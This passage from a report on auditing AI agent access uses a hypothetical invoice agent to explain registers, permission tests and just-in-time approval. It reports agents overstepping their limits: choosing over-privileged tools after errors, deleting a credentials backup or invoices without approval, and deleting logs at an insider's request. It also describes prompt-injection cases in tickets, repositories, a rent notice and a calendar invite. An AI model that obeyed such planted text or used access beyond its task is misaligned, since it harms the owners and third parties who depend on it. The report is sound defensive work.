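Next, the auditor compares the 92 live identities with the 70 entries in the register. Suppose 66 match. The other 26 live identities have no entry, so the company has to find out who runs each one and either register it or shut it down. Four entries have no live identity. Those agents may have been retired, in which case the auditor checks that their credentials no longer work. They may also still be running somewhere the auditor did not look, in which case the auditor widens the search.

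The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not in the register. A missing entry then causes a failed request, which somebody will notice. The rule only works in systems that check the register, and it does not stop an agent that presents an employee's credentials.

A useful entry has at least five fields: owner, purpose, approved permissions, credentials and expiry. The invoice agent's owner should be a named person, such as the accounts payable manager, and its purpose could read "pays approved supplier invoices up to €2,000". The permissions should follow from that purpose. *Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026) sets requirements for putting an agent into use, including recording its owner when the agent is created and justifying its permissions against a stated purpose instead of copying them from an existing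 role or another agent.

The credentials field should list the invoice agent's three credentials, where the company stores them and when it last replaced them, but not the secrets themselves. The expiry date sets a time for the company to renew or end the agent's access, since the agent won't prompt that decision by resigning, as an employee might.

Many registers seem to fall short of this. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 21% of organisations had a real-time register of their agents, 32% had records that were not real-time, and 8% had no register. Strata Identity, an identity software firm, commissioned the survey, which the Alliance conducted in September and October 2025. Many organisations seem to keep more than one register, since 60% used a custom or standalone database and 42% used their identity provider.

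Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Organizations Now Use AI Agents for Sensitive Security Tasks* reports more positive results from a poll of 1,100 organisations by the security vendor Semperis. In the poll, 65% said they fully register, authenticate and authorise their AI identities in a formal system, and 6% said they do not track them at all. The two sets of results could both be true, because a formal system can be out of date.

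Token Security commissioned the survey about unknown agents, which drew 418 responses in January 2026. In it, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had found a previously unknown agent in the past year. If both figures cover all respondents, at least half gave both answers. Finding an unknown agent is partly a good sign, because it means someone was looking, but it should have made more respondents doubt that their lists of agents were complete.

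Ownership is just as scattered across teams. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, paid for by the identity vendor Aembit. Respondents named the security team as the main owner of agents' authentication and access in 28% of organisations, development or engineering in 21% and IT in 19%. Another 9% had no clear owner. These figures concern teams, so they do not show how many individual agents have a named owner.

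In the same survey, 33% did not know how often their organisation rotated agents' credentials (replaced them with new ones). Another 9% said it rarely or never did, while 20% reported continuous rotation or a new credential for each use.

A larger survey covers all non-human identities, including ordinary service accounts. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026), 8% of organisations rotated more than three-quarters of these identities' credentials every 90 days. SANS's statement that 92% fail to rotate the majority on that schedule seems too high. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* gives the sample as over 500 security professionals and reports that 59% rotated fewer than half each quarter and 15% did not know their rate. If those groups do not overlap, about 18% rotated between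 half and three-quarters of their credentials, and so did rotate a majority. The 59% figure is safer to cite. SANS Institute says that its sponsors had no role in the survey's design or analysis, whereas Aembit and Token Security helped write the questionnaires for their own surveys.

In *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), the security vendor Sophos surveyed 5,000 IT and security leaders and found that 34% of organisations rotated or audited non-human identities at least weekly. That figure would include any organisation that reviews its keys every week but never replaces them, so it cannot be compared with the SANS result.

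### Working out effective permissions

Even a complete register would not show what each identity can do. Borah, who works for the agent-security vendor Akto, notes that a company can report that it has inventoried 94% of its agent identities without knowing what any of them can reach. To learn this, the auditor works out each identity's effective permissions.

The auditor starts by collecting every grant. Some come from roles assigned to the identity and some from its groups, including groups nested inside other groups. Others are resource rules, which administrators attach to the thing being accessed, such as a mailbox's own list of who may open it. The auditor combines all of these and then removes anything that a denial blocks:

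**effective permissions = (roles + groups + resource rules) − denials**

In many systems a denial overrides any grant, but products differ, so the auditor has to follow each product's rules. Here is a possible result for the invoice agent, including what its API key allows.

| Operation | Granted by | Denied by | Can the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Invoice role | – | Yes |
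| Delete messages in that mailbox | Mailbox's resource rule | – | Yes |
| Look up suppliers | API key | – | Yes |
| Change suppliers' bank details | API key | – | Yes |
| Approve new suppliers | "Finance staff" group | – | Yes |
| Export the accounts | "Finance staff" group | Ban on exports by software accounts | No |
| Release payments up to €2,000 | Invoice role | – | Yes |

A deny rule has no effect at an enforcement point that does not check it. An administrator could add a rule in the identity provider barring the invoice agent from changing bank details, but the supplier database checks only the API key and would still accept the change. The "Yes" in that row would therefore remain correct.

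Permissions can also be more dangerous in combination. The agent in the table can approve a new supplier, enter its bank details and send it €1,900 without anyone else being involved. An agent can also use some permissions to gain others. If this agent could add accounts to groups, it could add itself, so the auditor would have to include everything those groups can do. The auditor compares the completed table with the approved permissions.

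When an agent works for a particular person, the auditor also takes the overlap of their effective permissions:

**permissions for the request = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions**

The symbol ∩ means "whatever is in both", so the clerk's €500 payment limit and the agent's own limits both still apply. If the clerk can read staff expenses but the agent cannot, the agent still cannot read them on the clerk's behalf.

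### Shared accounts and the confused deputy

An enforcement point can apply the overlap only if it can identify both who made the request and which agent is acting. A shared service account hides both. Suppose the company runs its invoice agent, expenses agent and payroll agent under one account called "finance-automation". That account needs the permissions of all three agents, so it can read salaries.

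A clerk who has no right to see salaries asks the invoice agent whether a supplier is also an employee and what that person earns. The agent queries the payroll system, which allows the request because it comes from "finance-automation". With separate identities, the system could have rejected the request on two grounds, because neither the clerk nor the invoice agent may read payroll data. The clerk has turned the agent into a confused deputy without stealing a password or breaking into anything.

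The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a more destructive case. An organisation gives an agent broad write access to company devices so it can install software updates. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs. Checking the insider's permissions as well would have stopped the deletion.

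These conditions are common. In the survey that Baron reports, 43% of organisations used shared or generic service accounts for agents, 31% ran agents under a human user's identity, and only 36% gave agents dedicated identities. Respondents could choose more than one answer. The report also says that 68% cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's, but the survey found that 68% could not do so "very clearly", which probably includes some who could do it fairly well.

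The overlap does not help when the harmful instruction comes from somewhere other than the user. In Borah's example, a support agent reads a customer's ticket containing a hidden line that tells it to look up a different customer's details and include them in the reply. The agent complies because, during a two-week pilot, someone gave it a token based on an existing role that could read the entire customer table. If the support worker using the agent is also allowed to read the whole table, the overlap does not block the lookup. Limiting the token to the account of the customer who wrote the ticket would have prevented the disclosure.

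The invoice agent acts for the company, so no user's permissions limit its own. If a forged invoice causes it to change a supplier's bank details, the supplier database will accept the change as long as the API key allows it.

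## How is it tested that an AI system has no more access than it needs?

After working out the invoice agent's effective permissions, the auditor judges whether they are excessive by comparing them with the permissions someone approved and the permissions the agent has used.

### Approved, granted and used

The approved permissions come from the company's register or approval records, and the used permissions come from the logs of the mailbox, payment service and other systems. "Granted" here means the effective permissions. Suppose the comparison over 90 days looks like this.

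| Permission | Approved | Granted | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Look up suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read purchase orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release payments up to €2,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record an invoice as paid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start a sub-agent to check details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel a payment before the bank sends it | Yes | Yes | No |
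| Read suppliers' year-end statements | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read archived invoices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read exchange rates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the bank-holiday calendar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Put a suspicious invoice on hold | Yes | No | No |
| Delete messages in the invoice mailbox | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change suppliers' bank details | No | Yes | No |
| Approve new suppliers | No | Yes | No |
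| View the company's bank balances | No | Yes | No |

The company approved 12 permissions and granted 15, and the agent used seven. Three measures follow from the table:

**unapproved share of grants = 4 / 15 = 27%**

**unused share of grants = 8 / 15 = 53%**

**missing share of approvals = 1 / 12 = 8%**

The auditor should also report that the agent lacks permission to put a suspicious invoice on hold, even though this is not excess access. Without that permission, the agent can only pay the invoice or leave it in the mailbox. Someone may also fix the problem in a hurry by giving the agent a much broader role.

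Percentages can mislead when the total changes, so it is better to report the counts as well. If the company removed the five approved permissions that the agent never used, the unapproved share would rise from 27% to 40% (4 of 10), even though the agent would have less access than before.

An unused permission may still be necessary. The agent reads year-end statements once a year, so a 90-day window will usually miss that use, and the agent needs to cancel payments only when something has gone wrong. But the company can remove access to the bank-holiday calendar if the payment service already allows for holidays. Only someone who knows the work can tell which unused permissions are needed, so the auditor takes the list to the agent's owner. The auditor also checks that the systems log the kind of use each permission allows, because many systems record changes but not reads.

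Identities normally use only a small share of their permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms in which they used only 1%. The invoice agent used a much larger share, 47%, but it could still change any supplier's bank details.

An agent's use of a permission also doesn't show that anyone approved it. Here the agent has been deleting invoices from the mailbox after paying them, perhaps because it had instructions to keep the mailbox tidy. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in which a user asked four coding agents to clean up a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, but three of the agents also destroyed a backup file containing credentials.

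Some companies set an agent's permissions by granting whichever ones they see it use. In this case, that would mean approving the deletion of invoices. The auditor should investigate any use of an unapproved permission as an incident, since the deleted invoices may be the only evidence for some of the payments.

### Severity and dangerous combinations

A plain count of permissions gives viewing a bank balance the same importance as changing a supplier's bank details. Testers can correct this by weighting each permission by the harm it could do. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases the weights on whether the effect can be undone and whether it reaches beyond the user. The weights are 1 for a reversible read or draft, 3 for a reversible action that affects a third party, 9 for an irreversible action that does not, and 27 for an irreversible action that affects a third party or moves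 money.

On this scale, the four unapproved permissions come to 16.

| Unapproved permission | Why | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| View the company's bank balances | Reversible, internal | 1 |
| Approve new suppliers | Reversible, affects a third party | 3 |
| Change suppliers' bank details | Reversible, affects a third party | 3 |
| Delete messages in the invoice mailbox | Irreversible, internal | 9 |

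The 11 permissions that were both approved and granted have a total weight of 39, with 27 for releasing payments, 3 for cancelling them, and 1 for each of the other nine. The weighted unapproved share is therefore 16 / 55, or 29%, barely different from the unweighted figure.

But this scores each permission as if the agent had no others. A change to a supplier's bank details can be reversed, but if the agent also pays the supplier, the money is lost. If the auditor therefore scores the permission to change bank details 27 instead of 3 because the agent can also release payments, the unapproved share becomes 40 / 79, or 51%.

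The exact weights matter less than their order. Sharma and colleagues recalculated their results with five other sets of weights, and the ranking of the systems they tested stayed broadly similar as long as the weights rose with harm. But very coarse scales can hide large differences in access. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests) and one that reaches 355.

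Auditors also check for combinations of permissions that no single identity should hold. Finance departments have long stopped the same person from both setting up a supplier and paying it, but the invoice agent can do both. Parkinson and colleagues adopt a rule against giving one agent all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. They cite a reported attack in which instructions planted in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish the contents.

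Even if the company removes every unapproved permission, the invoice agent still reads emails from strangers, sees suppliers' bank details and releases money. The auditor should therefore ask who accepted the risk of combining these three abilities, and what else limits it. The check should cover the agent and its sub-agents together, because splitting the abilities between them does not help if they pass information to each other.

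### Negative tests at the enforcement point

The comparison of permissions relies on settings, which an enforcement point may not follow. To test enforcement, the auditor uses the agent's own credential to send forbidden requests directly to each service, bypassing the model. The test uses dummy suppliers and a test payment account so that a request that wrongly succeeds doesn't affect real suppliers or move real money.

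When the service refuses a request, the auditor also opens the dummy record to confirm that nothing changed, since a service can make a change and then return an error. Next, the auditor repeats the request with an identity that is allowed to make it. If that fails too, the original refusal may have come from a mistyped supplier number rather than the access rules. Finally, the auditor sends some requests that the agent needs for its work, because a service that refuses everything would pass every test that expects a refusal.

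*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that least privilege has to be defined for the tools an agent can see, the step it has reached, the arguments it supplies (such as the amount and recipient of a payment), the data it gets back and the authority it delegates. Tests for the invoice agent could cover all five.

| What the test covers | Request | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
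| Tool | Ask the payroll system for a list of salaries | Refuse |
| Step | Pay an invoice before the bank details have been checked | Refuse |
| Argument | Pay €2,000.01 to an approved supplier | Refuse |
| Argument | Pay €1,400 to an account that is not on file | Refuse |
| Data | Ask whether a supplier exists | Answer without its bank details |
| Delegation | Release €1 with the sub-agent's token | Refuse |
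| Needed work | Pay exactly €2,000 to an approved supplier | Allow |

Tests of the arguments an agent passes to its tools are easy to leave out and probably the most valuable. Sharma and colleagues describe a banking task in which a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and update the rent. The agent needs to change the amount of standing order 7. An attacker has planted text in the notice to make the agent redirect standing order 6 to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a list of permitted tools has to allow both or refuse both.

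Ajar generates requests like these automatically. From 97 ordinary tasks in an existing benchmark, it produced 10,471 tests, each labelled with whether the protective layer should allow the request. A rule listing only the tools each task needed still allowed 36% of the unnecessary requests, weighted by harm. A rule that also fixed the exact arguments allowed 0.2%. Five real protective systems in their standard configurations allowed 8% to 30%. The benchmark's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on how Sharma and colleagues constructed the tests.

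Tests should also cover repeated requests. Zhou and Zhang point out that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the payment service receives a request for €1,400 but doesn't reply, the agent may send it again. The auditor should therefore submit the same payment twice and check that only one goes through.

### Why a model's refusal is not evidence

Asking the invoice agent to change a supplier's bank details would be a much quicker test, but a refusal would show the auditor only how the model responded to that wording on that occasion. The API key would still let the agent make the change if other wording persuaded it to. The protective layer would also remain untested, because the agent would not have sent it a request.

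Research on how agents choose tools shows that a refusal gives little assurance. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) used 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Three tools were standard, and three were more powerful, such as those that bypassed approval or used administrator rights. Any of the six could complete the task. The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would have worked.

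Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a powerful tool when it had not yet tried every standard one. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 65%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

The errors led GPT-5.2 to choose powerful tools much more often. It chose one immediately in five scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably prevent this. In one model, such training cut harmful behaviour on another benchmark from 42% to 7%, but the use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50% to 61%.

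That measure leaves out agents that try all three standard tools once and then use a powerful one, although trying again would have worked. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models and counted those cases too. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18% of scenarios, but used one at some point in 87%.

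They also tested whether it helps to label each tool with its privilege level, to instruct the model to prefer the least privileged tool, or to do both. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B.

| What the model received | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Task finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
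| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the model's early use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. Adding the instruction worked much better, though the model still used a powerful tool in 39% of scenarios. A company could reasonably use both measures, since they take little effort, but neither removes the model's permission to use the tools.

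Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked the safest in this experiment. It typically tried each standard tool once, reported the failure and stopped, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. An auditor who read only those replies might conclude that it had no access to the powerful tools, but all of them would have worked. Both studies used simulated tools and models that have since been superseded, so the rates for current agents may be quite different, but an agent that declines to use a permission would still have it.

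In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, Immuta's head of information security, suggests that buyers ask suppliers to demonstrate what happens when an authorised agent requests data it does not need. The demonstration shows whether the product blocks the request or only reports it afterwards. This is a good question, although Scott has an interest in the answer because Immuta sells software for controlling access to data.

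### What automated policy analysers can prove

Negative tests cover only the requests that someone thought to send. A program called a policy analyser can instead read a set of access rules and work out what they would allow in every case. NIST's *Access Control Policy Tool*, a prototype begun in 2009, does this with a model checker, which checks every situation the rules can produce for violations of a stated property.

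For the invoice agent, the property might be "no software account can approve a supplier". If the rules allow an exception, perhaps through a group nested in another group, the model checker can find it. If it finds none, the property holds for every request the model of the rules covers, which no number of negative tests can prove.

The NIST tool also uses combinatorial testing to generate tests to run against the real system. If requests can vary by four identities, five operations, three payment ranges and three supplier types, there are 180 possible combinations. A test suite that covers every pair of values could be much smaller, though it needs at least 20 tests (4 × 5). It would catch any fault that depends on just two values, such as a particular identity performing a particular operation.

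NIST's guide, *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017), describes formal checks for rules that are inconsistent, giving conflicting answers to the same request, or incomplete, giving no answer to some requests. According to its abstract, an access model and its implementation also do not necessarily express the policy explicitly.

For the invoice agent, a proof about the identity provider's rules would not cover the supplier database, because the database does not check those rules. An analyser also cannot determine whether the company should have approved a permission.

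Proofs are even harder to rely on when a language model makes the access decisions, because a proof about the rules from one run would not cover the next. Sharma and colleagues tested some systems in which a model writes new rules for each task, and others in which a model judges each request. When they ran each system three times on identical input, any two runs agreed on 91% to 98% of decisions.

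### When to test again

Test results go out of date when something they depend on changes. The company should decide in advance which changes require a new test, so that retesting doesn't depend on someone remembering it during a software release.

| Change | What it may affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, or a new version of one | Granted permissions and combinations | Comparison, combination check and negative tests of that tool |
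| New role, group or credential | Granted permissions | Comparison and negative tests |
| New purpose or payment limit | Approved permissions | Comparison and tests around the new limit |
| Update to a gateway or other enforcement point | Whether it refuses forbidden requests | All negative tests at that point |
| New model | What the agent tries to do | Tests of behaviour, then a review of used permissions |
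| New prompt or tool description | What the agent tries to do | The same as for a new model |

Replacing the invoice agent's model does not change what the supplier database accepts from the agent's API key, so the negative tests of the database remain valid. However, the agent may well use different permissions with the new model. For example, it might use its permission to approve suppliers in the first week, even if it never did so with the previous model.

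Small changes to tool descriptions can have large effects on which tools a model uses. As a control, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues added to each description a note about the tool's typical response time, expecting it to be irrelevant to privilege. With the note, DeepSeek-v3.2's early use of powerful tools rose from 19% to 31%, partly because the model was less likely to give up without trying any tool.

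If a model takes part in access decisions, the negative tests should also be repeated when that model is replaced. Sharma and colleagues ran four of the protective systems with a smaller model making the decisions, and all four then allowed fewer of the requests that tasks needed. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, notes that a provider's update to a hosted model can change how strictly the model assigns permissions without the customer knowing. Companies that depend on a hosted model should therefore also test on a fixed schedule.

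### Need judged by role or by task

Before any of these tests can be run, somebody has to decide what access the agent needs. Companies usually decide by role, so an agent has all the access its job might require at any time. They can instead decide by task and give it only what its current task requires. For example, the invoice agent's role includes releasing payments, but it doesn't need that access while it is only comparing an invoice with a purchase order.

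Noyan compared the two approaches using 600 written requests to agents at a fictional company with six departments. Each request had a label showing which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the requests to predict the permissions from the text, and tested it on the other 100. Noyan also compared the trained model with a simple method based on word frequencies and with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples.

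In the results, an over-grant means that a task got at least one permission it did not need, and an under-grant means that it lacked at least one it needed. The same task can have both.

| Method | Tasks with an over-grant | Tasks with an under-grant |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Noyan then measured exposure by giving each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to risk. An agent with all 15 permissions scores 31. Limiting permissions by department, the study's version of a role, removed 27.9% of this exposure on average, leaving a score of about 22. Adding task limits from RoBERTa-large, with somewhat stricter settings than those in the table, raised the average reduction to 84.4%, leaving about 5.

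That difference is large, but it is measured against an agent with every permission, and any limit looks good by that comparison. The task limits still removed a substantial share, 78%, of the exposure that remained under role limits alone.

More importantly, the "removed" exposure includes permissions that tasks needed. Adding role limits to the task limits removed another 0.2 percentage points of exposure, entirely by blocking a needed permission in each of two tasks. With both limits, exposure fell by 84.4%, but 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed (under-grants), up from 21% with task limits alone.

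Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for using the system to block access in practice. Fewer than 10% of tasks could have an under-grant, where the system withholds a permission the task needs. Precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, had to average at least 0.90 across the permissions. No version met both conditions. The strictest settings had a precision of 0.941 but under-grants in 27% of tasks. Using a fixed list to decide who could send external email reduced under-grants to 18% of tasks, with a precision of 0.940.

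With only 100 test requests, the 21% rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 30%, so the failure to get below 10% was probably not due to chance. All the requests were legitimate. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who influences the task description could get the system to grant too much access, but the study did not measure how often that would happen.

Noyan attributes the remaining errors largely to permissions that were too broad. A single permission covered reading any database, whether the data was public or highly sensitive, and it accounted for 34% of the remaining weighted over-granting. A company with one permission for reading everything in its supplier database would have the same problem. Splitting that permission into "read names and addresses" and "read bank details" would help more than a better method of assigning it.

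Noyan's design also had rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. With task limits in place, these rules had no further effect. With role limits alone, they blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would not have used both permissions and were blocked only because the role included both. A better version would let the agent use either permission and then refuse the other, but Noyan did not test it.

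Larger models also make mistakes when setting permissions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that in AuthBench, a test of how well models set permissions for coding tasks, frontier models both withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that they did not. There may also be more than one correct set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima* argues that different sets can each be minimal for the same task, although people usually treat least privilege as a problem with one solution.

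As a compromise, Microsoft (2026) recommends giving agents task-based roles that are limited to specific resources. The invoice agent, for example, could have one role for checking invoices and another for paying them. This approach requires no prediction, but someone has to design the roles and keep them up to date.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a more flexible arrangement called elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can get more for a limited time, within an outer boundary set by its owner, but these extra permissions draw on a budget that refills gradually. A separate service grants and revokes permissions, so these limits do not depend on the agent's cooperation.

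The cost depends on how powerful the permission is, how close the agent is to a forbidden combination, and how often it has asked recently:

**cost per minute = closeness multiplier × sum of (power × repetition factor)**

In the example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The forbidden combination is again untrusted input, sensitive data and an outward channel. The multiplier is 1.5 if the agent's session has involved one of these, and 3 if it has involved two. The service refuses any permission that would add the third, whatever the budget. It also records what the session has involved, so an agent cannot read private data, give up that permission and then publish what it read.

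Suppose a coding agent has to fix a fault in a public repository. It has already read comments from strangers, so reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute (1.5 × 1). Writing to a public repository counts as a channel to the outside, so reading and writing together use 12 units a minute (3 × (1 + 3)). An agent that reads for six minutes, writes for six and then gives up both permissions uses 93 units, including a small addition for the repeated request. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

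In a second example, the agent receives planted instructions to collect its user's private code and publish it. The ceiling on combinations blocks publication. The budget runs out after the agent has gained access to eight private repositories, and the service withdraws access to all eight. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and simulated both examples, so neither is evidence that real agents would behave this way.

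Under the budget, an agent starts with 600 units and gains five each minute, so it can spend at most 900 in an hour unless its owner adds more. This limits exposure rather than harm, since an agent can leak a file in seconds. The limit also holds only if every route to the company's systems goes through the issuing service, which would rule out an API key like the invoice agent's. The proposal also assumes that someone has labelled sensitive data and untrusted input correctly.

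It is still unclear whether agents would respond to the costs. In the later experiment by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools, which partly answers the question. The experiment did not include a budget, so nobody has yet tested the full proposal.

The invoice agent would fail the rule on combinations because its job involves all three elements. The company would have to approve an exception for each payment or divide the work. One session could read the emails and extract the supplier, amount and invoice number into a fixed form. A trusted check could then remove everything else, and a separate session could make the payment without seeing the email. This division would take more work to build, but it would make it much harder for hidden instructions to reach the session that makes the payment.

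### Smaller exposure against blocked work

Tighter access can make AI systems fail more often and cost more to run, and an audit focused on excess permissions will miss this. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with and without typical company restrictions. The strictest policy limited network access, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy prohibited.

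The agents mostly kept going when the policy blocked them. The additional failures were mainly runs that timed out or produced a wrong solution. In this experiment the agents saw only ordinary system errors, with no explanation that a policy was responsible. Elastic least privilege would give a reason for each refusal and suggest a less demanding alternative where one exists, which might reduce the wasted work.

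Restricting a narrow tool may also push an agent towards a broader one, if the company leaves that available. Yang and colleagues found that errors made agents more likely to choose powerful tools. Those errors were temporary faults, not refusals, but it would be sensible to expect a similar effect from restrictions.

A system can block more ordinary work without giving better protection. Two of the systems that Sharma and colleagues tested, Progent and AC4A, allowed 10% and 11% of unnecessary requests, respectively. Progent had no effect on the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed, while AC4A reduced it from 86% to 51%. A company that compared the two only on security tests would see little difference.

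Asking a person to approve each exception does not reliably limit access, because people get used to saying yes. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests.

Suppose the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a week. If a system like Noyan's set its permissions and had the same 23% rate of under-grants, staff would have to deal with about 46 invoices a week, which would defeat much of the purpose of having the agent. The extra work might be justified for a general-purpose assistant, because role limits barely restrict an assistant that does everything.

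The invoice agent does the same job every day, so the company does not need to predict what each task requires. It can write exact rules, for example that the agent may pay only approved suppliers, only to the account on file and only up to €2,000. These rules can still block legitimate work. In Ajar, the rule that fixed the arguments let through 91% of the requests that tasks needed, and 21 of 92 tasks had at least one needed request blocked. The company could first log the requests its rules would refuse, then correct the rules before enforcing them.

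The company should not wait for those logs before dealing with the most dangerous permissions. It should remove the agent's ability to change bank details at once, because nobody approved it, the agent's job does not require it, and the possible loss is large. An unnecessary permission to read the bank-holiday calendar can wait for the next review.

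## How is privileged AI access controlled and evidenced?

Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the company still needs a way to update their bank details after removing the invoice agent's permission to do so. Staff could make the changes by hand, or the agent could prepare each change for a separate service to make once a person has approved it. The second option saves some typing but adds several parts that can fail, and the auditor has to test each of them.

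### Which access is privileged

Changing bank details and approving suppliers are privileged actions, like releasing payments, because they affect where money goes. The list of privileged access should also include people's control over the agent, which companies easily overlook. An engineer who can edit the agent's instructions but has no permission to release payments might still get the agent to pay by adding the line "invoices from this supplier need no further checks". The payment log would show only the agent's name.

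| Power over the agent | What someone could do with it | What the auditor asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Edit its instructions | Tell it to skip the check on bank details | The history of edits, with a second person's approval of each |
| Add or change its tools | Connect a tool that sends supplier data elsewhere | Tool lists from two dates, with approvals for the differences |
| Change its permissions | Restore the access that the company removed | Each service's own record of permission changes |
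| Replace its model | Install one that follows hidden instructions more readily | Deployment records and test results for the new model |

Administrators of the services that approve, make and log privileged changes belong on the list too. Other people may have similar power without being classed as administrators. If the agent consults a payment policy on a shared drive, everyone who can edit that document can influence what the agent pays. A vendor that hosts the agent may be able to replace its model, in which case the auditor also needs the vendor's records.

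### One change of bank details

Suppose a paper supplier emails the company details of the supplier's new bank account. The invoice agent sends the access service a request with the supplier's number, the old and new accounts, and the email. The access service checks the request against fixed rules, such as which kinds of change this agent may request. According to Biometric Update, NIST's ten tenets separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, so these rules should run outside the model.

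If the request passes, the accounts payable manager phones the supplier on the number already on file and then approves the change. The access service grants just-in-time access only after this approval, by issuing a credential that can make this one change and expires after five minutes. The agent keeps the same identity and gains extra rights temporarily, which Microsoft describes as the usual arrangement. Microsoft also warns that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

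The access service gives the credential to a credential broker, a service that holds secrets and uses them for other programs. The broker makes the change, so the agent never sees the credential. The practitioner's article in Biometric Update describes a similar service for granting access to a dashboard. That service takes the approved details from the workflow record, regardless of the agent's output, and checks that the approver still has authority. With that design, a hidden instruction could not make the invoice agent substitute another account number after the manager's approval. Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's consultation, proposes separate containers for the untrusted agent, the broker and the privileged program that does the work.

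When the change is complete, the credential expires, and the access service, broker and database each keep a record. Each step can fail differently.

| Step | Possible failure | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent copies the wrong account number | The supplier's email, compared with the request |
| Policy check | The access service reuses an out-of-date decision | A test request sent just after a rule changes |
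| Human approval | The manager approves without phoning | The phone system's records for that day |
| Just-in-time credential | It covers other suppliers or lasts too long | The rights and expiry time in the token record |
| Execution by the broker | The agent reaches the database by another route | A change in the database's log with no matching broker entry |
| Expiry | The credential works after its time limit | An attempt to use it in the sixth minute |
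| Log entry | Someone alters or deletes the record | A comparison of the three systems' logs |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the policy-check failure with an agent that handles customer support tickets. The organisation gives a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up, and an attacker later takes over that component. Because the agent still relies on stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can reach account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request, and then move on to the agents handling billing and refunds.

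The location of the check also affects what it can catch. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a calendar assistant asked to summarise a user's meetings for the week. One invitation contains a hidden request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A check next to the model can block the email, but a sub-agent that calls the email tool directly would bypass it. A check at the email service inspects every message, but the only information it has is that the token is valid and the recipient is external. Without more context, it has to block all external email or let this message through.

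The company therefore needs both checks. The access service has the agent's reason for the change, and the supplier database can reject any change that arrives without approval. The access service provides very little protection if the agent's old API key can still edit bank details.

### Recording who acted and what they could do

With a shared account, the database's log would show only "finance-automation". OAuth Token Exchange, by Jones and colleagues, lets a token identify both the person whose authority it carries (the subject) and whoever is using that authority (the actor, in a field called "act"). One actor entry can also contain another, to show earlier steps in the chain. Here, the manager's approval delegates authority for one change, so the token could contain the following:

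| Part of the token | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Accounts payable manager |
| Current actor | Credential broker |
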